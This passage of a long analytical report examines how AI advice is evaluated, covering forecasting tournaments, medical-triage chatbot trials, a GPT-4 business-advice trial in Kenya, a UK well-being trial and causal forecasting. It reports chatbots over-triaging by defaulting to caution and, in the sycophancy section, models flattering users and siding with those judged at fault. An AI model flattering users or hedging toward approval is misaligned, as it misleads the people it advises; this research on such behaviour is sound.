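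Easy questions shrink the gap between two forecasters in much the same way. If both teams are almost certain and right, the head-to-head score is close to zero. Adding 99 such questions to the spring tournament would have cut the Pros' lead from 1.25 points to about 0.6. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so their outcomes already looked nearly certain before anyone forecast.

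The topics may also be far from the user's own. Sport made up 76% of the events in Prophet Arena. Alur and colleagues consider some tournament questions irrelevant to policy or economics, such as ForecastBench's on chess players' ratings and Metaculus's on podcast rankings. Good Judgment complains that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little more than a look at the data. An AI system that can read hundreds of pages in minutes has an advantage on such questions, but it may have less of one on a question about a family business or a local election with hardly any published information.

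Tournaments also need questions that someone can settle. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring bot tournament, and the rest had to be settled within a few months. Many questions that matter to users are vaguer or take longer to settle. Alexander asked an AI forecaster for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, a second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three forecasts may rely on the same published evidence and share its mistakes, and nobody can score them until 2040.

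A user can test a system on questions like their own by collecting them from their work, asking for forecasts before the answers are known, and recording the results. A hospital manager might do this with weekly admissions and have about a hundred answers in two years, or much sooner with separate forecasts for each ward. A hundred answers would be enough to reveal gross overconfidence, but not to choose between two good systems. Someone who buys a house once a decade will never have enough cases, so they have to judge how similar their question is to those the system has already answered.

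Even well-chosen questions are usually only about what will happen. De Neufville argues that decision makers are unsure what to do with a single probability, because they also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. A manager deciding whether to open another ward needs a conditional forecast for each choice, but only the forecast for the option chosen can be checked against the outcome.

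## Chatbots giving medical advice to the public

When someone asks a chatbot about a severe headache, usually nobody records what the headache turned out to be, so researchers can't check the advice against the outcome as tournament organisers do. They check it against a reference standard instead, most often the agreed judgment of a panel of doctors. Users also play a larger part than in the earlier cases, because a chatbot knows only what they type, and they then have to pick out the useful part of its reply.

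### The Oxford trial

A team led from the University of Oxford tested this whole chain in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios of illness at home. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care on a five-point scale (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance) and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers.

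Given the full scenarios without a human user, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the model users', so the control group named one in at most about 48% of cases. No two groups differed significantly in how often they chose the right level of care.

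The important decision here is where to seek care. The models' users were worse than the control group at explaining what might be wrong, but they chose where to seek care about as well. The models therefore had little or no value for this decision, which is different from doing harm. Bean and colleagues go too far in a public summary when they conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment, because that holds only for naming conditions. With 600 answers per group, each comparison of care choices also has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a gain of four or five points.

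The models on their own were not very accurate at choosing the level of care. Llama 3 chose the right level in only 48.8% of cases, so even users who copied its choice every time would have been wrong about half the time.

### Where the right answer was lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows where the right answers disappeared:

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
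|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| During the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, accuracy in identifying relevant conditions fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer. More than half of the loss therefore occurred after the user had already seen a relevant condition on screen.

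The earlier loss occurred partly because users left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two other participants, given a scenario about bleeding around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding, so the different answers were partly justified. GPT-4o's worse mistake was to reassure the first participant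 without asking how the headache had started.

The later loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than someone picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant said they made their choice because the AI had seemed confident.

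Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any listed condition was relevant. This favours longer lists, and a model working alone may list several conditions where a person lists one. The scoring can't explain why the control group did better than the people using the models, since people in both groups answered the same question.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

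Developers often test models' medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, but their scores had little connection with how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in medical language and asks for one answer, so it tests neither of the steps at which the trial's participants lost information.

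The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, instructed to use plain language and to claim no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did much better than the human participants, choosing the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their results also varied much less than those of the human participants. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

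The simulation's scores were too high, and they also didn't rank systems and scenarios correctly, so they were of little use even for comparison. Its scores for the level of care only weakly predicted real users' scores, and its scores for naming conditions did not predict them at all. A developer who improved a chatbot until simulated patients did well would have little reason to expect real patients to benefit.

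### Doctors as the reference standard

In the Oxford trial, three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, revising the scenario until they thought the best choice would be unambiguous to a trained professional. Four other doctors then listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined the four lists to define the relevant conditions. A combined list can only grow as more doctors contribute, so a panel of eight would have made it easier to name a relevant condition and raised everyone's score.

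Panels often reach agreement by removing the hard cases. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested chatbots on 150 questions about breathing problems and dropped any question for which their five clinicians could not settle on a stable answer. This makes the scores easier to defend, but readers can learn little from them about cases on which good doctors differ.

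Studies that don't remove disagreement between raters can show a considerable amount of it. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), two critical care doctors rated the output of two AI triage tools on six-point scales. They gave exactly the same rating 68% of the time for one tool and 49% for the other, although their ratings were rarely more than one point apart.

Errors in the reference standard lower the score of a good adviser and hide differences between advisers. Suppose there are five levels of care, and the panel picks the truly best one in 80% of cases and one of the other four at random in the rest. An adviser that always picks the best level would score only 80%. A second adviser that picks it 60% of the time, with random errors unrelated to the panel's, would score

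0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 × ¼ = 0.50,

where the last term covers cases in which both make the same mistake. A true difference of 40 points has shrunk to 30. An adviser that had learned the panel's own habits could score 100% while being right in 80% of cases, and would beat the perfect adviser.

An evaluator could preserve the disagreement among doctors by recording that, say, seven out of ten would send the patient to A&E. That proportion describes medical opinion and does not mean the patient has a 70% chance of being seriously ill. Two doctors can agree that the chance is 3% and still disagree about whether that justifies a night in A&E.

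### Under-triage and over-triage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage sends someone to a lower level of care than they need, and over-triage sends them to a higher one. In the cost-loss model used earlier for Finley's tornado forecasts, under-triage is a miss and over-triage is a false alarm.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who ask about a headache need hospital treatment. One chatbot sends 200 of the 1,000 to A&E, including all ten emergencies. Another sends only 20, including six of the emergencies. The second gives the right advice to 98.2% of people and the first to 81.0%. But the second misses four emergencies, while the first causes 176 more needless trips. If *c* is the cost of a trip divided by the harm it could prevent, the first chatbot is better when

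4(1 − *c*) > 176*c*,

or when *c* is below about 0.022. That is probably true for almost anyone who might have bleeding around the brain, but for a problem that can safely wait until morning, the second chatbot would be better.

The same reasoning applies to the two tools that Heerschap and colleagues tested on 10,030 emergency cases from hospital records. One under-triaged 13.1% of cases and over-triaged 29.5%, and the other under-triaged 29.8% and over-triaged 27.4%. The second tool's under-triage rate was 16.7 percentage points higher and its over-triage rate 2.1 points lower, so it would be preferable only if an average over-triage did more than eight times as much harm as an average under-triage. The first tool's under-triage rate was much higher among the most urgent cases, at 67.1%, though it nearly always erred by a single level.

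Chatbots working alone can lean heavily towards caution. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors were over-triage. With an ordinary prompt, the models always recognised the test's two emergencies, but they correctly advised self-care in only 13.4% of the cases where it was appropriate. Someone who would have seen a doctor anyway gains nothing from being told to see one. The participants in the Oxford trial tended instead to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, with or without a model.

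In the UK, a needless visit to A&E takes up the patient's evening and lengthens the wait for everyone else. A patient thinking only of themselves would therefore go at a lower probability of serious illness than the health service would like. A panel that picks the "right" level of care has already weighed these burdens, usually without stating how. A patient who lives three hours from a hospital or has to pay for the visit might reasonably weigh them differently.

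### How the format of a test changes the result

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 written cases and reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, a figure that drew wide attention. The figure comes from 33 of 64 responses, all to variations on four cases, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The variations changed details such as the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask questions.

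*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of this result came from the test itself. The first experiment, released in March, used 17 new scenarios and five leading models. In an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

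This seemed to show that multiple-choice tests make chatbots look more dangerous than they are. But a later version of the paper added a second experiment with the original 60 cases and six models, and there the effect ran the other way:

| Format | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
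| Patient's wording, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 21% |

All the free answers counted as under-triage had told the patient to get care the same day. On the four-level scale, C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and D meant going to the emergency department now. Same-day care was between the two, and the graders scored it as C. Many free answers also told the patient to go to hospital if they had some further sign, which a chatbot could have asked about in a real conversation.

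Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that no single figure for under-triage can be trusted without knowing how the questions and answers were formatted. The format may change what a model recommends as well as how graders score it, and their experiments can't fully separate the two effects. They did not test ChatGPT Health, so they haven't shown that the original figure was wrong for that product.

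### Newer models

The three models in the Oxford trial were already old when the results appeared in February 2026. The researchers had collected their data between August and October 2024. Such lags are common in medical research. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication, compared with three months for preprints. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% had tested a family that its developer had discontinued. The few that tested a family still in development were no further behind than other studies, so slow procedures don't seem to be the main reason for the lag.

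No published randomised trial appears to have measured whether members of the public make better decisions about care with a model released in 2026. Tests of such models without users are easier to find. In July 2026, Xiao and colleagues put their 150 questions to three of them. On the 50 questions that described emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These figures can't be compared directly with the Oxford ones, because the questions and scales differ.

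Better medical knowledge alone would not have helped the Oxford participants much in identifying conditions, since the older models could already name a relevant one in 94.9% of cases. It might have helped them more in choosing the level of care. Newer models could also be better at getting information from people, but the little evidence on this is discouraging.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, studied what they call the preformulation gap, the distance between a patient's vague first complaint and a problem clear enough to act on. They wrote four cases that began with messages such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and revealed the danger only later. In July 2026 they gave the cases to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply already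 included self-care advice. In the vomiting case, no model began by asking about long-term illness or medication, although the patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection.

The researchers then added a short instruction to ask about urgency first, challenge risky plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician. Early self-care advice disappeared in all 12 combinations. But only one of the three models now asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply, so the instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than it brought out the decisive fact. The study used four invented cases, one run of each and no real patients, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

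### Could better interfaces close the gap?

Defenders of medical chatbots can reply that the Oxford trial tested general-purpose chatbots, and that a system designed to interview patients would do better. Three studies by Google researchers support part of this reply.

In the largest study, *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots. One let the user guide the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among participants who later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the lists from those four chatbots were on average 27.6% more accurate. A list counted as accurate if its first five entries included the reported diagnosis.

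This is good evidence that interviewing can recover information that users leave out. It doesn't address what users do with the answer, which accounted for the larger loss in the Oxford trial, and a list of five possibilities may make it harder for them to choose. Participants in that trial kept a relevant condition in at most about half of the conversations that mentioned one. If a perfect interview had raised the rate of mentions to 94.9% and participants had still kept only half, they would have named a relevant condition in about 48% of cases, roughly the same as the control group, which used search engines.

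The other two studies measured how people felt about the conversation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao et al., 2025), 130 people used two chatbots for their own health questions and rated the one that asked for more context as more helpful and better tailored to them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson et al., 2026) compared a structured chatbot with a plain one built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among respondents who used the structured version to prepare for a doctor's appointment, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain version.

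Doctors who read the conversations in that study also rated the structured chatbot's preparation as more comprehensive. But their ratings didn't correlate significantly with the patients' ratings, so a developer can't treat patient satisfaction as evidence of good advice. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much either version added to what people would have done anyway.

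The missing experiment would give one group a chatbot that uses a current model to interview them, let another group use their normal sources, and compare where people in each group decide to seek care. The chatbot could also end with one clear recommendation, state what would change it, and ask the user to repeat the plan back. Each of these features might bring the quality of users' decisions closer to that of the model's answers, and researchers could test them separately.

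## Business and personal advice tested in randomised trials

A milk seller in Kenya asked an AI assistant what else to sell. The assistant suggested tea and coffee, cereal, bread, sweeteners and other dairy products. The seller tried cheese and yoghurt, couldn't find a reliable supplier, and later reported that the yoghurt hadn't worked. This doesn't show that the advice was bad, because yoghurt might have sold well with a better supplier, and bread might have done worse. A panel of experts couldn't tell whether the advice was good either, because that depends on the customers of one shop.

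A randomised trial can measure the value of such advice without anyone marking it right or wrong. Researchers use a lottery to decide who gets the adviser, wait, and compare how the two groups are doing. Nobody can observe what the milk seller would have earned without the assistant, but the lottery makes the groups alike on average in everything except access to it. The estimate is therefore simple:

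value of the adviser = average outcome with it − average outcome without it.

This is the saving in the numerator of relative economic value. Evaluators of weather forecasts calculate it from users' costs and losses. In a trial, researchers can measure it directly, even if nobody knows the costs or what the adviser said. But they can't measure the denominator, the saving from perfect advice, because nobody knows what perfect advice would have earned the milk seller. The result is an amount of money or a number of points on a scale, which doesn't show how much better an adviser could do.

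### Small businesses in Kenya

The milk seller took part in a field experiment that Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements and followed them from May to November 2023. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. After surveying everyone's sales and profits three times, the researchers randomly chose 322 owners to receive an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. It answered each business question with three to five numbered suggestions, and owners could reply with a number to learn more about that suggestion.

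The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. The guides served as a placebo, since earlier research had found that people rarely read such guides and that sending them has no effect on a business. Owners reported their own profits, and those who have been given help may exaggerate their results to please the researchers. Giving both groups something should make that bias similar in each.

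Four more surveys over about two months showed no detectable average effect. Monthly profits averaged 25,987 Kenyan shillings in the group with the assistant and 25,699 in the other. In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues estimated the average effect on an index of sales and profits at 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. (A standard deviation measures how widely businesses differ from one another.) That interval rules out effects as large as the 0.5 standard deviations that others had found when workers used AI for writing and customer support. It is consistent with a modest benefit, about as large as that of human business training.

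The average combined two opposite results. Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers had planned to compare businesses that started below the median with those that started above it. With the assistant, the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse than similar businesses without it, while the stronger ones may have done over 15% better. The evidence for harm is firmer than the evidence for benefit, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 respectively after correcting for the number of tests.

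Owners in both halves asked similar questions and received similar advice, so Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners carried out. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the stronger owners picked ideas that fitted their business. One rented out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another sold cold drinks to people waiting at a car wash. The weaker owners more often cut prices and bought advertising, which raised costs without bringing in enough customers to pay for them.

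The survey answers partly support this. Among the weaker owners without the assistant, about 41% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. It made no clear difference among the stronger owners. But 55% of the stronger owners without the assistant also mentioned discounts or advertising, so these can't be bad ideas in general. They may hurt businesses that have little profit to give away.

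The explanation is also less certain than the result because the lottery determined who got the assistant but not who had good judgment. Owners of stronger businesses probably differed in other ways too, such as how much money they had to invest. In the 2024 draft, the explanation for the same split was that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems, but later analysis of the same experiment replaced it.

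It is also unclear how many of the owners without the assistant were already using AI. The article for managers says that 80% of participants had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool, but the study's tables show that 38% of the owners without the assistant had been using ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment. If the tables are right, the trial partly compared one AI adviser with another, which would make the assistant's effect look smaller than it was.

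### Value that depends on the user's judgment

Finley's tornado forecasts also helped some users and harmed others, depending on the users' stakes. Otis and colleagues attribute the different outcomes among the Kenyan owners to their ability to choose from a list.

A small model shows how the two kinds of dependence are related. Suppose a good suggestion raises an owner's profit by *g*, a bad one lowers it by *l*, and the owner picks a good one with probability *s*. Following the assistant then pays on average when *sg* is greater than (1 − *s*)*l*, or

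*s* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

In the cost-loss model, acting saves *L* − *C* when action is needed and costs *C* when it is not. Substituting these for *g* and *l* turns the right-hand side into *C*/*L*, the cost-loss ratio. If a good suggestion brings in 1,500 shillings a month and a bad one loses 1,000, the threshold is 0.4. Given the same list of suggestions, an owner who picks a good one 60% of the time gains 500 shillings per choice on average, while one who does so 30% of the time loses 250.

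A weather forecaster supplies the probability, and the user compares it with a cost-loss ratio they may already know. The Kenyan owners had to estimate much of the probability themselves. A fruit grower can look up the price of running the sprinklers, but an owner who is bad at telling good advice from bad may well not realise this, and so has no reason to ignore the assistant. Participants in the medical trial led from Oxford showed the same weakness, choosing among a chatbot's suggestions little better than at random.

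A table of hits and misses can't show how the value of advice varies with the user's judgment. Otis and colleagues found that its value depended on the business owners' past performance. They could show this only because they had measured that performance beforehand and included enough high and low performers.

Calibrated probabilities would help, because users who know their own stakes can't lose on average by acting on them. The owner of a fast-food stall near a bus terminus asked the assistant for something similar when he wanted to know how many customers he might gain or lose by changing his menu. The assistant replied that this was hard to quantify without specific data, and listed possible gains and losses without numbers. That was probably honest, but it left him to guess which suggestions were likely to be profitable. Otis and colleagues suggest giving such tools more information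 about each business, and giving weaker users tighter limits and warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins. They have not tested whether either would prevent the losses.

### Personal advice and well-being

Profit is easy to define, but researchers testing advice about health, work or relationships first have to decide what counts as a good result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, chose well-being. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, who each talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025.

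A lottery assigned them to one of nine versions of the conversation. In eight of them, participants discussed a problem of their own with their health, career or relationships. These eight covered every combination of three choices:

- The model's instructions either stressed safety, drawing on methods from psychological therapy, or kept safety guidance to a minimum.
- The model gave either specific steps to take or only general advice.
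- The model either had the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers or did not.

Participants in the ninth, the control, chatted about a hobby or interest. The researchers measured everyone's well-being before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% came back. They combined ten questionnaires, on things like mood, anxiety, sleep and feelings about work, into a single score.

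At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, which got advice about hobbies. In the first group, personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and neither of the other two choices made a reliable difference. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign that users don't adjust their trust to the stakes. That needn't be a mistake, because high stakes can be a reason to act on advice as well as to doubt it.

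The advice had a lot of influence on participants but little measurable value to them. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on well-being than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up the gap was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so any lasting advantage over casual conversation was probably very small. Advice given with access to personal details improved well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with advice given without them, but only to the level of the hobby group.

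Without a control group, someone could have wrongly concluded from the same data that the personal advice improved well-being, or that the chatbot worsened some people's mental health. People who followed the personal advice gained 0.11 more well-being by the follow-up than people who didn't, but the gap was 0.17 among people who had talked about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change something in their lives, or more inclined to report good news. About 6–8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety over the period, but the rate was much the same in the advice and hobby groups.

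Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation is better than none. A claim of forecast skill is similarly limited by the choice of reference forecast. The researchers also filtered out replies that their software flagged as harmful, about 0.09% of messages, so participants got slightly safer advice than ordinary users of the same model would have.

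### Flattery and satisfied users

Asking users whether they liked the advice is much easier than following them for weeks. Ratings would be good enough if people preferred the advice that served them best. They probably don't when a language model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with its users too readily or flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested this case.

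Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to mean percentage points, because it includes cases in which the human rate was zero. Those cases were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of the posts.

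The 51% alone is weak evidence of flattery, because a model that chose at random would side with half of the posters the forum had blamed and condemn half of those it had cleared. An evaluator needs both rates to separate bias from error, as with hits and false alarms in forecasting. Stronger evidence comes from 3,027 general requests for advice, where people endorsed the user's action in 39% of clear verdicts and the models endorsed it much more often.

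Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested what flattery does. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that was set up either to flatter them or not to. The table gives the effect of the flattering replies compared with the critical ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

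| Participant's rating | First imagined quarrel study | Second imagined quarrel study | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask this adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. A developer who chose between the two advisers by user ratings would pick the flattering one.

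For the imagined quarrels, the forum's verdict serves as a reference standard, and flattery moved people away from it. The live chats had no such standard, and some participants may really have been in the right. Even so, at least one adviser must have moved people's views of themselves away from the facts, because random assignment should have left the two groups in the right about equally often, yet one group rated itself a full point higher. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral adviser for comparison, so they can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. They had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

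Users also have trouble noticing the problem. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the flattering and critical models equally objective. One model, asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, called his actions "unconventional" and credited him with sincerely wanting to understand the relationship. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues note that personal questions lack a ground truth, which makes flattery hard to detect in any single answer. Detecting it requires comparing many answers with an outside standard.

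Experienced raters may not solve this. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked people who give advice in their work, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to compare AI replies with popular Reddit replies to 50 posts about self-discipline. Without knowing which replies came from AI, they preferred the AI replies, by a wider margin when asked about long-term benefit. They also rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. In the UK trial, GPT-4o's advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. The topics differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but raters' guesses about long-term benefit are forecasts that still need to be checked.

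People's ratings of a chatbot can change even when its advice doesn't. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use affected how useful, competent and close to them the chatbot seemed more than its remembering them or knowing their details did.

Flattery is closely related to hedging in the meteorologists' sense. Imagine an adviser who thinks there is a probability *p* that an impartial panel would find the user at fault, and who reports *q*. The part of the expected Brier score that depends on the report is (*q* − *p*)². Now suppose users mark the adviser down in proportion to how much blame they hear, which adds a penalty of *kq*. The total is lowest when 2(*q* − *p*) + *k* = 0, or

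*q* = *p* − *k*/2.

With *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.4, the adviser does best by reporting 0.5. Any weight on approval makes the score improper. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers already train models on users' immediate satisfaction, and that this has probably made the models more likely to appease people, though their experiments didn't test the effect of training.

Murphy called a forecast consistent when it matches the forecaster's private judgment. A model trained on approval may have no such judgment, but an evaluator can still test it for flattery by giving it the same account of a quarrel twice, first as if one party were asking and then as if the other were. If the model puts the chance that the first party is at fault at 30% when that party asks and 70% when the other does, its answer depends on who is asking.

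### What limits a trial

Trials need many people because most of the variation in profit or happiness has nothing to do with the adviser. With *N* people split equally between two groups, the 95% interval for the average effect extends about 4/√*N* standard deviations either side of the estimate. For 640 people that is 0.16, which Otis and colleagues reduced to 0.11 by adjusting for each business's earlier performance. Reducing it to 0.05 by the same method would take about 3,100 owners. Estimating the difference in effect between two halves of the sample as precisely as the overall average takes four times as many people, so a trial large enough to show that an adviser is harmless on average can be much too small to show whom it harms.

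Even a huge trial can't identify which individuals gained or lost from the advice, since nobody lives through the same months both with and without the adviser. The average effect also gives equal weight to a shilling lost by a struggling shop and a shilling gained by a thriving one. Someone who thinks the struggling shop's loss matters more could reject an assistant that raised total profits.

As with medical chatbots, the models tested are often outdated by the time a trial is published. GPT-4 was a few months old when the Kenyan owners began using it, but several generations behind by the time managers could read about the results in 2026. Findings about people may last longer than findings about models. For example, users would probably still enjoy being told they were right, even if a newer assistant left out generic tips that don't suit a small shop.

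A company with millions of users could run a trial in days by giving a new version of its chatbot to a random half of them. But the outcomes it could measure that quickly are ratings and return visits, which flattery improves.

Researchers choose which outcome to measure and when to measure it. A shop that spends money on new stock may look worse after two months and better after a year. Good advice about a pension or a mole may not improve well-being for decades, if ever. Cheng and colleagues treat a willingness to apologise as a good result. That seems right for most of the quarrels they used, but someone who stops apologising to a bullying partner would count as harmed on the same scale. Letting users judge the results avoids imposing the researchers' values, but it works only if the advice hasn't changed the users' standards.

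## Advice on policies when only one option is tried

The researchers in Kenya could compare hundreds of businesses with and without an adviser, but a government deciding whether to close schools during an epidemic has only one country. If it closes them, nobody will see how many people would have fallen ill with the schools open. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because a hurricane takes the same course whatever they forecast. Officials base policies partly on forecasts, so the advice affects which outcome we can observe.

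A user also needs more from advice about a policy than from advice about a storm. In the cost-loss model, protecting a house doesn't change the chance of a tornado, so one probability is enough. A policy is meant to change the chance of harm. If that chance is *p*₀ without the policy and *p*₁ with it, adopting the policy pays on average when

*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *C*/*L*,

where *C* is the cost of the policy and *L* is the loss from the harm. An 80% chance that hospitals will overflow is no reason to close schools if the chance would still be 78% afterwards. Both *p*₀ and *p*₁ are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome on the supposition that somebody takes a particular action.

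### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

Even a conditional forecast that passes every check can mislead someone who wants to know what a policy does. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks, for example, whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The right answer may be yes, because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues into the next year. Voters could not learn from that answer whether Democratic policies harm the economy.

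The same thing can happen with school closures. Suppose half of all outbreaks are severe, and officials close schools in 90% of the severe ones and 10% of the mild ones. The chances that hospitals overflow are:

| | Schools closed | Schools open |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outbreak | 60% | 80% |
| Mild outbreak | 10% | 20% |
| All outbreaks | 55% | 26% |

The best forecasts an adviser can give without knowing how severe an outbreak is are a 55% risk if schools close and a 26% risk if they stay open. Both forecasts will be perfectly calibrated. But an official who took the difference between them as the effect of closing schools would think that closing adds 29 percentage points to the risk, when it removes 20 points in a severe outbreak and 10 in a mild one.

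*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) writes the conditional forecast as P(*Y* | *X*) and the causal one as P(*Y* | do(*X*)), where "do" means someone sets *X* from outside. The two are equal when a lottery decides who gets *X*, as in the Kenyan trial. They are also equal within each of the first two rows of the table, because severity is the only influence on both the officials' choice and the outcome.

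Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that an AI could approximate a causal forecast by making separate conditional forecasts for every combination of the relevant circumstances. Ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. The method works only if the list of circumstances includes everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, and leaves out anything the policy itself changes, such as how many parents stay at home. At least one company already does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

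### How a proper score can reward bad advice

Suppose a minister can fund one of two job-training programmes. Programme A has a 50% chance of meeting its target, and programme B has a 10% chance. An AI adviser knows both probabilities and gives a forecast for each programme. The minister funds the programme with the higher forecast, and an evaluator later gives that forecast a Brier score.

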